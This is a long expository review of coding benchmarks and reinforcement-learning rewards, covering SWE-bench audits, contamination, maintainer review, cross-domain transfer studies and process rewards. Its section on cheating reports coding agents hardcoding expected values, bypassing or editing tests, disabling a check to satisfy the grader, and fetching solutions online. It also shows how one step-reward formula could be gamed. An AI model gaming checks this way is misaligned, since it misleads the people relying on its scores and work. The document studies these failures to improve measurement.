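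To look for more cases of such memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to draw out details, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced a task's description and its gold patch from little more than the task's identifier.

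These memories affect how to read a score. A model that scores 80.9% has solved about 404 problems. If all of them are among the 418 that the audit did not find faulty, it has solved 97% of those 418. If 31 of them are among the 82 faulty problems, it has solved 89% of the 418. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

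OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting the score. The published evidence doesn't quite establish this conclusion. The faulty tests show a measurement problem that would exist whatever the models had trained on. The recited patches show that the training data included some solutions, but OpenAI gave only examples and didn't estimate how much this exposure raised scores. The exposure could easily have been accidental, since the code is public and developers commonly train models on public repositories. There is also no sign that it happened during reinforcement learning.

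### SWE-bench Pro

In the same post, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks built from repositories in much the same way. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

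An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The faults included overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements, descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests with such low coverage that they passed incomplete fixes. Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

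Low coverage raises scores, while the other faults mostly lower them, so subtracting the 30% from 100 doesn't give the highest honest score. Without the low-coverage tasks, about 23% of the benchmark is faulty by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. If no model could pass those faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be around 75 to 77%, which is below the best model's score of 80.3%.

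This conflict could have several explanations. Models may be able to solve some of the unfair tasks, particularly if they study the surrounding code and follow its naming conventions. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full benchmark that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the maximum score between 76% and 85%. Models may also have had access to the answers. OpenAI's earlier tests had found some contamination in Pro, though less than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

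The second audit contains even less evidence about training than the first. A rise of 57 points in eight months is consistent with developers having built many similar environments, but also with better general programming ability. OpenAI looked for faults in the tasks, and no audit of tasks can distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing between them would require testing the same models on a different kind of programming work, in a comparison like the one in Hybrid-Gym.

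### What a model would learn from these tests

The audits concern tests used for measurement, but training sets built the same way are likely to contain the same faults. When faulty tests are used as a reward, they change what the model learns in addition to giving wrong scores.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the pylint task and ten contain a working fix, but only one of the ten happens to call its new function `get_annotation`. GRPO strongly reinforces that attempt and makes the other nine correct solutions less likely, exactly as if they had been wrong. The name is of no use in other tasks, but the habits that led to it may be useful. Training reinforces a good habit if the model found the name by studying how the project names similar functions, but it reinforces recall if the model remembered the project's later versions.

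Tests that are too broad would reward a model for changing more than the issue describes. In the SymPy task, only an attempt that also repairs the two unmentioned faults gets any reward. A programmer who asks for one small change may not want a model that tends to make others.

When the hidden tests have low coverage, a fix that handles only the tested case earns the same reward as a complete one, so training doesn't favour the complete fix. It may even discourage it, because a larger change has more chances to break a regression test. Since the model can't read the hidden tests, it would learn how much work is usually enough to pass.

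A model that can see the tests doesn't have to guess what they check, but it might also tamper with them or write code that only works on the tested inputs. Zhu and colleagues used deliberately strict tests in their environments and found that the model needed access to them to have a realistic chance of passing. Their system restores the original test files before grading, which undoes any edits the model made. The model could still write code that returns the expected values for the tested inputs and nothing useful for others.

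Most of this is inference from how the reward works, since neither audit trained a model on the faulty tasks. But developers have seen the most blatant version. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes in its study of cheating that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that made tests pass during training without implementing the requested change. Some agents wrote the expected values directly into the code, and others bypassed the tests.

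### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even sound tests check only part of what makes a patch acceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified repositories reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

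Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

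Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the issue is direct evidence of low test coverage in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find this fault because it examined difficult problems, and a problem looks easy when wrong patches pass its tests.

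METR's results are also hard to reconcile with the other half of OpenAI's audit. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. We would expect more valid patches if narrow tests were common throughout the benchmark. But OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's sample came from three repositories and included patches by weaker models. Maintainers also reject patches for reasons unrelated to the tests. The two results could both be right if unfair tests are concentrated among the hardest problems, which decide the ranking of the best models.

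The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The study also found that GPT-5's code was of clearly lower quality than that of Anthropic's recent models. A reward based only on hidden tests can't favour better code of this kind, because a clumsy patch and a clean one get the same score if both pass.

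### Cheating during a test

A model can also pass by evading the task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US standards agency NIST in November 2025, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. In either case, the score is not a valid measure of how well the model repairs software.

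CAISI, which is part of NIST, searched its old evaluation records and found two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified: solution contamination, where the model finds the answer during the test, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Some agents had used their internet access to read newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. One agent, asked to repair a bug that triggered one of the program's internal checks, gamed the grader by disabling the check.

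Successful cheating was rare. CAISI found solution contamination in at least 0.1% of the records for this benchmark and grader gaming in at least 0.2%. These are minimum figures for models from 2025 and earlier, but on that evidence cheating distorted the scores far less than faulty tests did. Unsuccessful attempts were more common. Several agents edited the test files, which didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

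Rare cheating is a bigger concern in training because training reinforces it. In the *Background* to the study, NIST raises the possibility that models learn such strategies during reinforcement learning and then use them in evaluations. NIST also points out that cheating makes comparisons unfair, since a model that respects the intention of a task scores lower than an equally able one that doesn't.

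### Coding tests in late 2026

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Pro, it named no replacement but asked for new benchmarks written from scratch by experienced developers, because pull requests record a conversation between colleagues and their tests were meant to check one particular change. In February it had cited GDPval as an example to follow. GDPval tests professional work, with tasks written privately by experts and results graded by trained reviewers. This avoids public solutions and rigid tests, but it is expensive, and expert judgements can vary widely. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches their own projects had accepted.

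Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argued in November that many coding leaderboards don't deserve the trust companies place in them. His proposed rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", would require whoever runs a leaderboard to publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that second score would have distinguished a model that solved 97% of the fair problems from one that solved 89%.

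Some newer benchmarks try to avoid the faults by design. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, and the program's user documentation. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite, and the agent has no internet access and no project history to copy from. The tests compare behaviour, so the names of internal functions don't matter. If the documentation leaves something out, the agent can run the original program to find out what it does.

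This is a good reason to trust ProgramBench more than a test that depends on unstated names, but ProgramBench still has limits. The original programs are public, so models may have seen their code in training. An AI agent wrote the tests, which can still miss behaviour that users care about. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks that the company Vetto built on the same idea, adds further controls against duplicate tests, unfair tasks and loopholes. Vetto also recommends the format for reinforcement learning, because a program with many separate tests can earn partial reward long before it is finished.

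## Eighteen open models tested outside their training subjects

The Hybrid-Gym comparison showed that practice at one kind of programming can help or harm another. Developers usually hope for broader transfer, with practice at mathematics or code also improving a model's answers to medical or legal questions. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 18 open-weight models for such transfer and then trained several of their own. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, concludes that gains carry over only between subjects that call for similar reasoning. For small models, there is fairly good evidence that practice at mathematics and code does little for knowledge subjects, but the evidence that differences in reasoning are the cause is weaker.

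### Before and after

The researchers started from 466 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They picked 12 whose reinforcement learning data was disclosed, then added the Absolute Zero models, which generate their own training tasks, and other sizes of the original 12. They tested each of the resulting 18 models and its base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables.

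The change in a subject is an average over its benchmarks, weighted by the number of answers graded:

Δ = Σ Nₜ Rₜ (trained accuracyₜ − base accuracyₜ) / Σ Nₜ Rₜ

Here Nₜ is the number of problems in benchmark t and Rₜ is how many times the researchers ran it. They ran two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, 16 times each and every other benchmark once. AIME's 30 problems therefore count as 480 answers and AMC's 40 as 640, compared with 500 for MATH-500 and 1,319 for GSM8K.

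DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had practised only mathematics. It gained 5.2 percentage points on AIME, 1.4 on AMC, 5.0 on MATH-500 and 7.6 on GSM8K, so its in-domain change is

(480 × 5.2 + 640 × 1.4 + 500 × 5.0 + 1,319 × 7.6) / 2,939 = 5.4

The paper's text gives 5.1, its table 5.4. On the other twelve benchmarks DeepScaleR gained 1.7 points.

Averaged over all 18 models, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Results varied widely, with eight models getting worse in their training subjects and six improving outside them. Without the three Absolute Zero models, the average gain in training subjects is 0.2 points. Skywork-o1 and the finance model Fino1 lost 26.4 and 27.9 points outside their training subjects, and excluding only those two, the average change outside training subjects is −0.2 points.

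Those two large losses seem to come partly from how the models formatted their answers. Skywork-o1's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would score about 50%, so most likely the grader could no longer find answers in the required form. Fino1 fell from 32.6% to 12.8% on PubMedQA, where the answer is yes, no or maybe. A model that stops answering in the requested form is less useful, but its score is poor evidence about whether reasoning transfers.

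The comparison also covers more than reinforcement learning, because the developers of some models, including Fino1, used supervised training as well between the two versions compared. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with each method. Supervised training on a stronger model's long solutions cut its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.2% to 42.3%, while its score was 70.0% after reinforcement learning.

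### Three sets of 40,000 problems

To remove such differences, Hu and colleagues trained three models from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems, and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects, leaving out those that only tested recall of facts. All three runs used GRPO with the same settings, a reward of 1 or 0, and one pass through the data in batches of 64, which took 625 steps.

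These are the changes from the base model in percentage points, with every benchmark in a subject counted equally:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but not the reverse. Training on knowledge questions improved performance on mathematics but apparently hurt it on the knowledge benchmarks themselves. With the paper's own weights, the mathematics model gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 outside it.

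The small gain on code from training on code depends on weighting the benchmarks equally. The code model rose from 11.2% to 25.3% on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks, but fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on HumanEval, which has 164. Weighting every answer equally instead makes the gain considerably larger.

The losses in the last column come mostly from one benchmark. On FinBench, a finance test, the base model scored 52.0% and the three trained models scored 44.7%, 47.2% and 41.4%. On the other four knowledge benchmarks, the mathematics model's average score did not change and the code model's rose by 0.2 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that training on mathematics and code did not help with these subjects, but not that this training did general harm.

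More surprisingly, the knowledge model got worse at knowledge tests. Its average reward rose by 71% during the run, so it did learn its training questions. But the grader rewarded answers that matched a reference string, and the questions came from many subjects, so "in-domain" is a loose description of tests on contract law or medical abstracts. Hu and colleagues similarly say that knowledge tasks lack a shared logical template.

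### Other algorithms, models and lengths

The researchers repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm and a different base model:

| Mathematics training | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 | 5.06 |
| 1.5B model, DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 | 5.23 |

They read the similar differences as a sign that weak transfer comes from reinforcement learning itself. But the Llama model improved outside mathematics, which matters more than the difference to someone deciding whether to use it. Much of its improvement came from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, where its score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can hardly have taught it that much medicine, so it probably learned to finish with an answer that the grader could read.

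Longer training widened the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. Between 100 and 1,200 steps, the in-domain gain rose from 1.7 to 4.7 points and the out-of-domain loss rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points. Stopping too early is therefore unlikely to explain the main runs' results, although 1,200 steps is far fewer than the 10,400 used for R1-Zero.

After one pass through the data, the longer run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, below the base model's 84.2% and the 87.1% of the main mathematics model, which had also made one pass. Yet it beat both on AMC, which is harder. The DAPO model shows the same pattern. A real loss of mathematical skill would not produce these results, so the way the models wrote their answers, or the way the researchers extracted them, probably differed between runs. An error of 10 points on one benchmark is large compared with out-of-domain changes of 1 or 2 points.

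Small in-domain gains also make the transfer results harder to interpret. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested several models that developers had trained from the same distilled 1.5B model, averaging over three or ten random seeds depending on the benchmark. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly. STILL-3 and Open-RS3, which are also among the 18, showed no significant gain even in mathematics. A model that learned almost nothing in its own subject has little to transfer, so its flat scores in other subjects are weak evidence about transfer. The study found much clearer gains when reinforcement learning started from models that had only been pre-trained.

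### Similarity of reasoning

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the kinds of steps that each subject requires. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of the reasoning as, for example, restating the question, planning, carrying out a step or checking. For any two subjects they then compared the shares of each type with the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

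Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two subjects. J is zero when the shares are identical, and about 0.04 when one subject divides its steps 50:50 between two types and the other 60:40. J was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. Between benchmarks within the same subject, J averaged 0.15 for mathematics, 0.14 for code and 0.19 for knowledge.

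The order fits the similarity account, but it rests on three pairs of subjects. The divergence between two subjects is also the same in both directions, while transfer was not. Mathematics practice helped with code, at a distance of 0.18, but code practice did not help with mathematics. Knowledge practice helped with mathematics at a distance of 0.29 and failed on knowledge benchmarks that were closer to each other. The researchers suggest that mathematics is more fundamental than code, and that knowledge reasoning is a "conceptual superset" of the structured kind. Both ideas fit the results, but counting step types doesn't test either. Two subjects can also have the same share of "carrying out a step" when the step is algebra in one and reading a contract in the other.

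The evidence for the superset idea from existing models is shaky. The paper reports that models trained on knowledge data gained an average of 21.4 points in mathematics. According to the paper's list, four of the 18 models had trained on finance, chat or following instructions, but not on mathematics or code. Applying the weighted formula to their published scores gives changes of +24.0, +2.0, −3.5 and −10.6, an average of about 3. The 24-point gain came from NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME. NVIDIA had also given it supervised training in mathematics and code.

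A more direct measure of similarity comes from the training updates themselves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, compare the gradients that different subjects produce. A gradient gives the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the training loss, so a training step goes the opposite way. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for subjects A and B, and η is the size of the step, then one step on A has roughly this effect on B:

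change in B's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and practice at A also lowers the loss on B. Yang and colleagues used this to choose which of six subjects to practise next, favouring those whose gradients aligned with the others'. Average accuracy was up to 2.8 points higher than when the choice depended only on how much the model was currently learning from each subject. This supports a form of the similarity account in which similarity depends on the model and the stage of training as well as the subject.

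It might also explain why studies disagree about mathematics. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, mathematics was among the least transferable subjects. Practice on tables raised accuracy at predicting what programs do by 14.6 points, while the same amount of practice on mathematics raised it by 5.0. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics transferred best of four subjects, improving results on the other three.

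### Studies with wider transfer

Transfer looks much broader in studies that start from a model that has only been pre-trained. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.6% to 57.7%, and its score on a programming benchmark from 29.7% to 40.6%. On HeadQA, the Spanish medical exam, the model gained only 2.6 points.

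Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, report the result that is hardest for the similarity account to explain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on separate sets of 5,000 prompts. Training on competition mathematics with an answer checker raised its MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a model of human preferences that never received a reference answer, raised it from the same starting point to 79.2%. Chat requests have little in common with competition problems, so shared reasoning patterns can't easily explain the second gain. The explanation from the coin-toss experiments, that training brings out abilities the model already has, fits better.

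Answer format explains little of that gain, because the base model failed only 1.8% of the MATH-500 problems due to formatting. It may explain more in code, for which the researchers report no such breakdown. Mathematics training raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 32.9% to 87.2%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to start out that much worse at programming, so part of its gain was probably skill it already had that the first test failed to measure.

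*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) largely avoids this problem, because its 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 14 million supervised examples before any reinforcement learning. Mathematics practice then raised its AIME 2024 score from 56.0% to 77.7% and its GPQA-Diamond score from 42.7% to 58.5%. Practice on science questions raised the GPQA-Diamond score only to 53.8%. Prior supervised training therefore doesn't prevent transfer. The in-domain gain was several times larger than in the 1.5B experiments, so there was more improvement to transfer. The paper suggests that its science benchmarks depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge, which would make them more similar to mathematics than law or medicine is. Mathematics practice made almost no difference on a test of software tool use (50.1% before, 50.3% after).

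### Several subjects at once

A developer who can't rely on transfer between subjects can train on every subject that matters. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a set of 92,000 problems covering mathematics, code, science, logic, predicting what programs do, and tables. In a controlled comparison, they trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters either on 3,000 problems from one subject or on all six subjects together, 18,000 problems in total. The mixture matched or beat single-subject training on most tests.

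Mathematics, code and science also improved when the model trained on other subjects, while the other three improved only when the model trained on them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which contains plenty of mathematics and code but few logic grids. Unlike Hu and colleagues' explanation, theirs depends on what the model already knows about the target subject, and it can explain why transfer works in only one direction. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of each subject the pre-training data contained, so this remains a hypothesis.

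The mixed run also had six times as many problems in total. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) controls for this within programming by holding the total at 20,000 problems. Spreading them over four kinds of code task instead of one gave better results in mathematics, which agrees with the experiments on puzzle generators.

Training on a wider range of subjects did not guarantee better results on unfamiliar tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all of GURU averaged 43.3% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4% for the best competing model. Fifteen of those benchmarks covered its six training subjects. On the other two, IFEval and LiveBench, it scored 35.8% and 18.6%, slightly below the 39.6% and 19.8% scored by a model trained mainly on science and mathematics questions. The 32-billion-parameter version matched its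 best competitor on IFEval and led by 5.5 points on LiveBench.

Hu and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of 13,333 problems from each of their three sets. Compared with the base model, it gained 1.9 points in code but lost 2.2 in knowledge and 3.6 in mathematics. The paper reports an overall improvement of 2.7 points, but its table compares the mixture with the worst single-subject result in each subject. The loss in mathematics comes largely from MATH-500, where the score fell by 18 points while the AMC score rose by almost 6, so the same measurement problem may have affected this run.

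In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model trained on five subjects in a single run performed about as well as one made by combining five specialist models, and took 58% of the computing time. It also scored 60.7% on the tool-use test, compared with 59.1% for the model trained only on tool use. Training on mathematics or any of the other subjects alone did almost nothing for tool use, but those subjects seemed to help a little when the training also included tool use.

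## Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

Most of the models in these transfer studies were rewarded only for the final result. That may be one reason their gains were often limited to problems similar to the training problems, since rewarding any method that reaches the right answer also reinforces methods that work only on those problems. The alternative is a process reward, which depends on the quality of the intermediate steps.

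Suppose a problem starts with six boxes of 8 pencils, adds 15 pencils, takes away 20 and doubles what is left. A model writes:

1. 6 × 8 = 48
2. 48 + 15 = 65
3. 65 − 20 = 43
4. 43 × 2 = 86

The second result is 2 too high and the third calculation comes out 2 too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer of 86 is correct. An outcome reward gives this solution full credit. A process reward that checks each calculation and averages the results gives it 0.5, and one that counts only the worst step gives it 0. The score also depends on how the grader checks each step. If it only compared each result with a reference solution, it would accept the third step, because 43 is the right number at that point, and the average would be 0.75.

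If a GRPO group contains this attempt and one sound solution, an outcome reward gives both 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. Averaging the step scores instead gives this attempt 0.5 and the sound solution 1, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Step scores can also separate attempts that all fail, so the model can learn from problems it doesn't yet solve. Some methods give each step its own advantage, so training can reinforce the first line of the pencil solution and discourage the second.

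### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to score reasoning steps is to have people read each one and mark it right or wrong. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of step scoring for mathematics problems with images, describes these labels as high-quality but slow and expensive to collect, especially when only experts can judge the steps.

A cheaper method needs only an answer key. The developer cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it many times, and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 do, the step gets 0.75. This measures how promising a step is, which can differ from whether it is correct. A sound first step on a very hard problem gets a low score because most continuations fail, while a mistaken step gets a high score if the model usually corrects it later. The method also takes a lot of computation, since scoring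 ten steps with 16 continuations each means generating 160 continuations for a single solution.

Another option is a judge model that reads the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes judges that write out their reasons before labelling a step, so they identify the error as well as giving a score. It trains such a judge for tasks in which a model searches documents. In these tasks, each step must be logically valid and supported by the passages found.

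Formal checkers are the most reliable source of rewards for individual steps. A proof assistant such as Lean guarantees that a proof is correct once it compiles, but someone has to write the proof in a formal language first. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to programs built from known components. Each component declares its input and output types, and a program checks every step against them. This check needs no labels or judgement, but a step with the right types can still be the wrong one to take.

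Checking each step with people, continuations or formal tools is often too slow or expensive to do throughout training. Developers therefore commonly use the results of these checks to train a process reward model, which predicts a score for each new step.

### Choosing answers by their steps

The best-known early study of process reward models, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used them to choose among finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and trained a version of GPT-4 as a grader to predict them. A second, fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the grader picked the one it scored highest. A solution's score was the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, so one bad step was enough to give the whole solution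 a low score. If the grader gave the steps of the pencil solution probabilities of 95%, 10%, 10% and 95%, the product would be about 0.9%.

The chosen solutions had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, later known as MATH-500. The researchers also tried 234 questions from recent exams, choosing among 100 solutions to each. The step grader chose a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. Its lead was 11 points in chemistry and 9 in physics, although all its step labels came from mathematics. Because the two graders had been trained on different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which the large step grader labelled in place of humans. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

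This is good evidence that step labels produce a better grader, and some evidence that its accuracy carries over to neighbouring subjects. It is weaker evidence about training. When a grader chooses among finished solutions, the model that wrote them never learns which mistakes the grader misses. In reinforcement learning, the model can find and exploit those mistakes. An earlier study cited by Lightman and colleagues found that step and outcome supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school problems.

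### Step rewards against answer rewards

A small experiment at New York University used both kinds of reward for training. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K's training set, with five attempts per problem and 580 steps. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in GSM8K's worked solutions, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. These are the final-answer scores on the 1,319 test problems:

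| Weight on the steps | Weight on the final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

The model trained with the process reward scored 10 points higher than the one trained with the outcome reward, even though the test counted only final answers. A model this small fails every attempt at many problems, and partial credit lets it learn from those failures. But besides dividing the solution more finely, the process reward draws on thousands of full worked solutions, while the outcome reward uses only their last lines. Palandye and colleagues also ran each condition just once, so a rerun could give a noticeably different gap. Their 33.13% baseline is little use for measuring the effect of training, because the untrained model had to answer without writing any reasoning.

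The reasoning itself did not improve in the way the paper's abstract suggests. On a sample of 45 test problems, only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were judged logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 56% for the untrained one. The process-only model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps on average, and 64% of its steps matched the reference, compared with 77% for the outcome-only model. Adding a little outcome reward seems to have helped. When the steps had 90% of the weight and the answer 10%, 60% of the solutions were well formed and 84% of the steps matched. The sample is small, and the researchers advise caution about their use of GPT-4o as a judge, but rewarding a model for correct steps evidently doesn't guarantee well-formed reasoning.

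All of these tests used problems of the kind the model had practised. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested whether step rewards help on harder problems, using models whose whole training they controlled. Each model had 100 million parameters and learned only from computer-generated arithmetic stories about zoos, schools and film festivals. The stories in pre-training needed 2 to 10 operations, and those in reinforcement learning needed 11 to 14. The test included stories that needed 15 to 20, which the pre-trained model could almost never solve.

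The program that generates a story also knows which quantities the solution needs and how they depend on one another. It accepts a step only if the model computes a required quantity, derives it from the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. The process score is the share of required steps that pass, and extra steps make no difference. The researchers combined this score with the usual reward for the answer:

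reward = α × outcome + (1 − α) × process

With α at 0.2, a mixture the researchers favour, a solution with the right answer but only half its steps correct scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. An attempt that gets 11 of 12 steps right but makes a mistake in the last one, and so reaches the wrong answer, scores 0.8 × 11/12, or about 0.73. Mostly correct reasoning can therefore score higher than a right answer reached through faulty steps. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that rewards the right answer only if every step is correct, under which both attempts score zero.

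Adding process scores raised pass@1 on the longer problems by 4 to 5%, and the models made fewer errors in the structure of their solutions. The 20:80 mixture gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning, and the strict rule also improved results substantially. The baseline was fair in using the same model, problems and algorithm, but the measurement was less neutral. Zhang and colleagues count a test solution as correct only if the answer and every required step are right, so the process reward trains directly for the test's own criterion. Some of the gain may come from models that would have reached the right answer anyway but now show the expected steps.

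The choice of training problems may have mattered more than the mixture. In the same study, training on stories just beyond the pre-training range raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems the base model had failed, while training on stories within that range brought no such gain on familiar problems. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning on suitably hard problems can extend a model's abilities. The experiment is a narrow test of transfer, because the longer stories use the same operations and settings as the shorter ones. It also relies on a step grader that has the complete solution, and such graders hardly exist outside generated problems.

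### Rewards computed inside the model

One way to do without reference solutions is to test how robust each step is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, start from the idea that sound reasoning should survive small changes that would upset a lucky guess. They call these changes counterfactual, but they don't alter the question. The model marks off the steps of its solution with tags, and the method takes the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at the end of each step, adds random noise to it, and computes how far the model's predicted answers shift. If u is the original state, u′ the noisy one, and q and q′ the predicted probabilities of the answers, the two parts of the reward are

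stability = average of exp(−‖q − q′‖² / τ)

expressiveness = average of ‖u′‖² / (‖u‖² + ε)

where τ sets how strictly the method penalises a shift and ε is a constant to prevent division by zero. The step's reward is its stability plus 0.9 times its expressiveness. Expressiveness should stop the model from writing empty steps, which would be stable simply because they contribute nothing.

The formulas don't seem to achieve this. The method scales the noise to the size of u, so on average the noise increases the squared length of u by a fixed proportion, α². The expected ratio is then about 1 + α², whatever the step contains. The method therefore has to rely on stability, and a confident error can be as stable as a correct deduction.

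If the implementation follows the method's published formulas, a model could also earn more by dividing its text into more steps than by answering correctly. Apart from a few extreme values that the method discards, an attempt's total is the outcome reward plus 0.8 times the sum of its step rewards, divided by the attempt's length. With a stability of 0.9 and an expressiveness of about 1, each step contributes 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.44. Before the division, a correct solution with three marked steps gets 1 + 3 × 1.44 = 5.32, while a wrong one of the same length with six marked steps gets 6 × 1.44 = 8.64.

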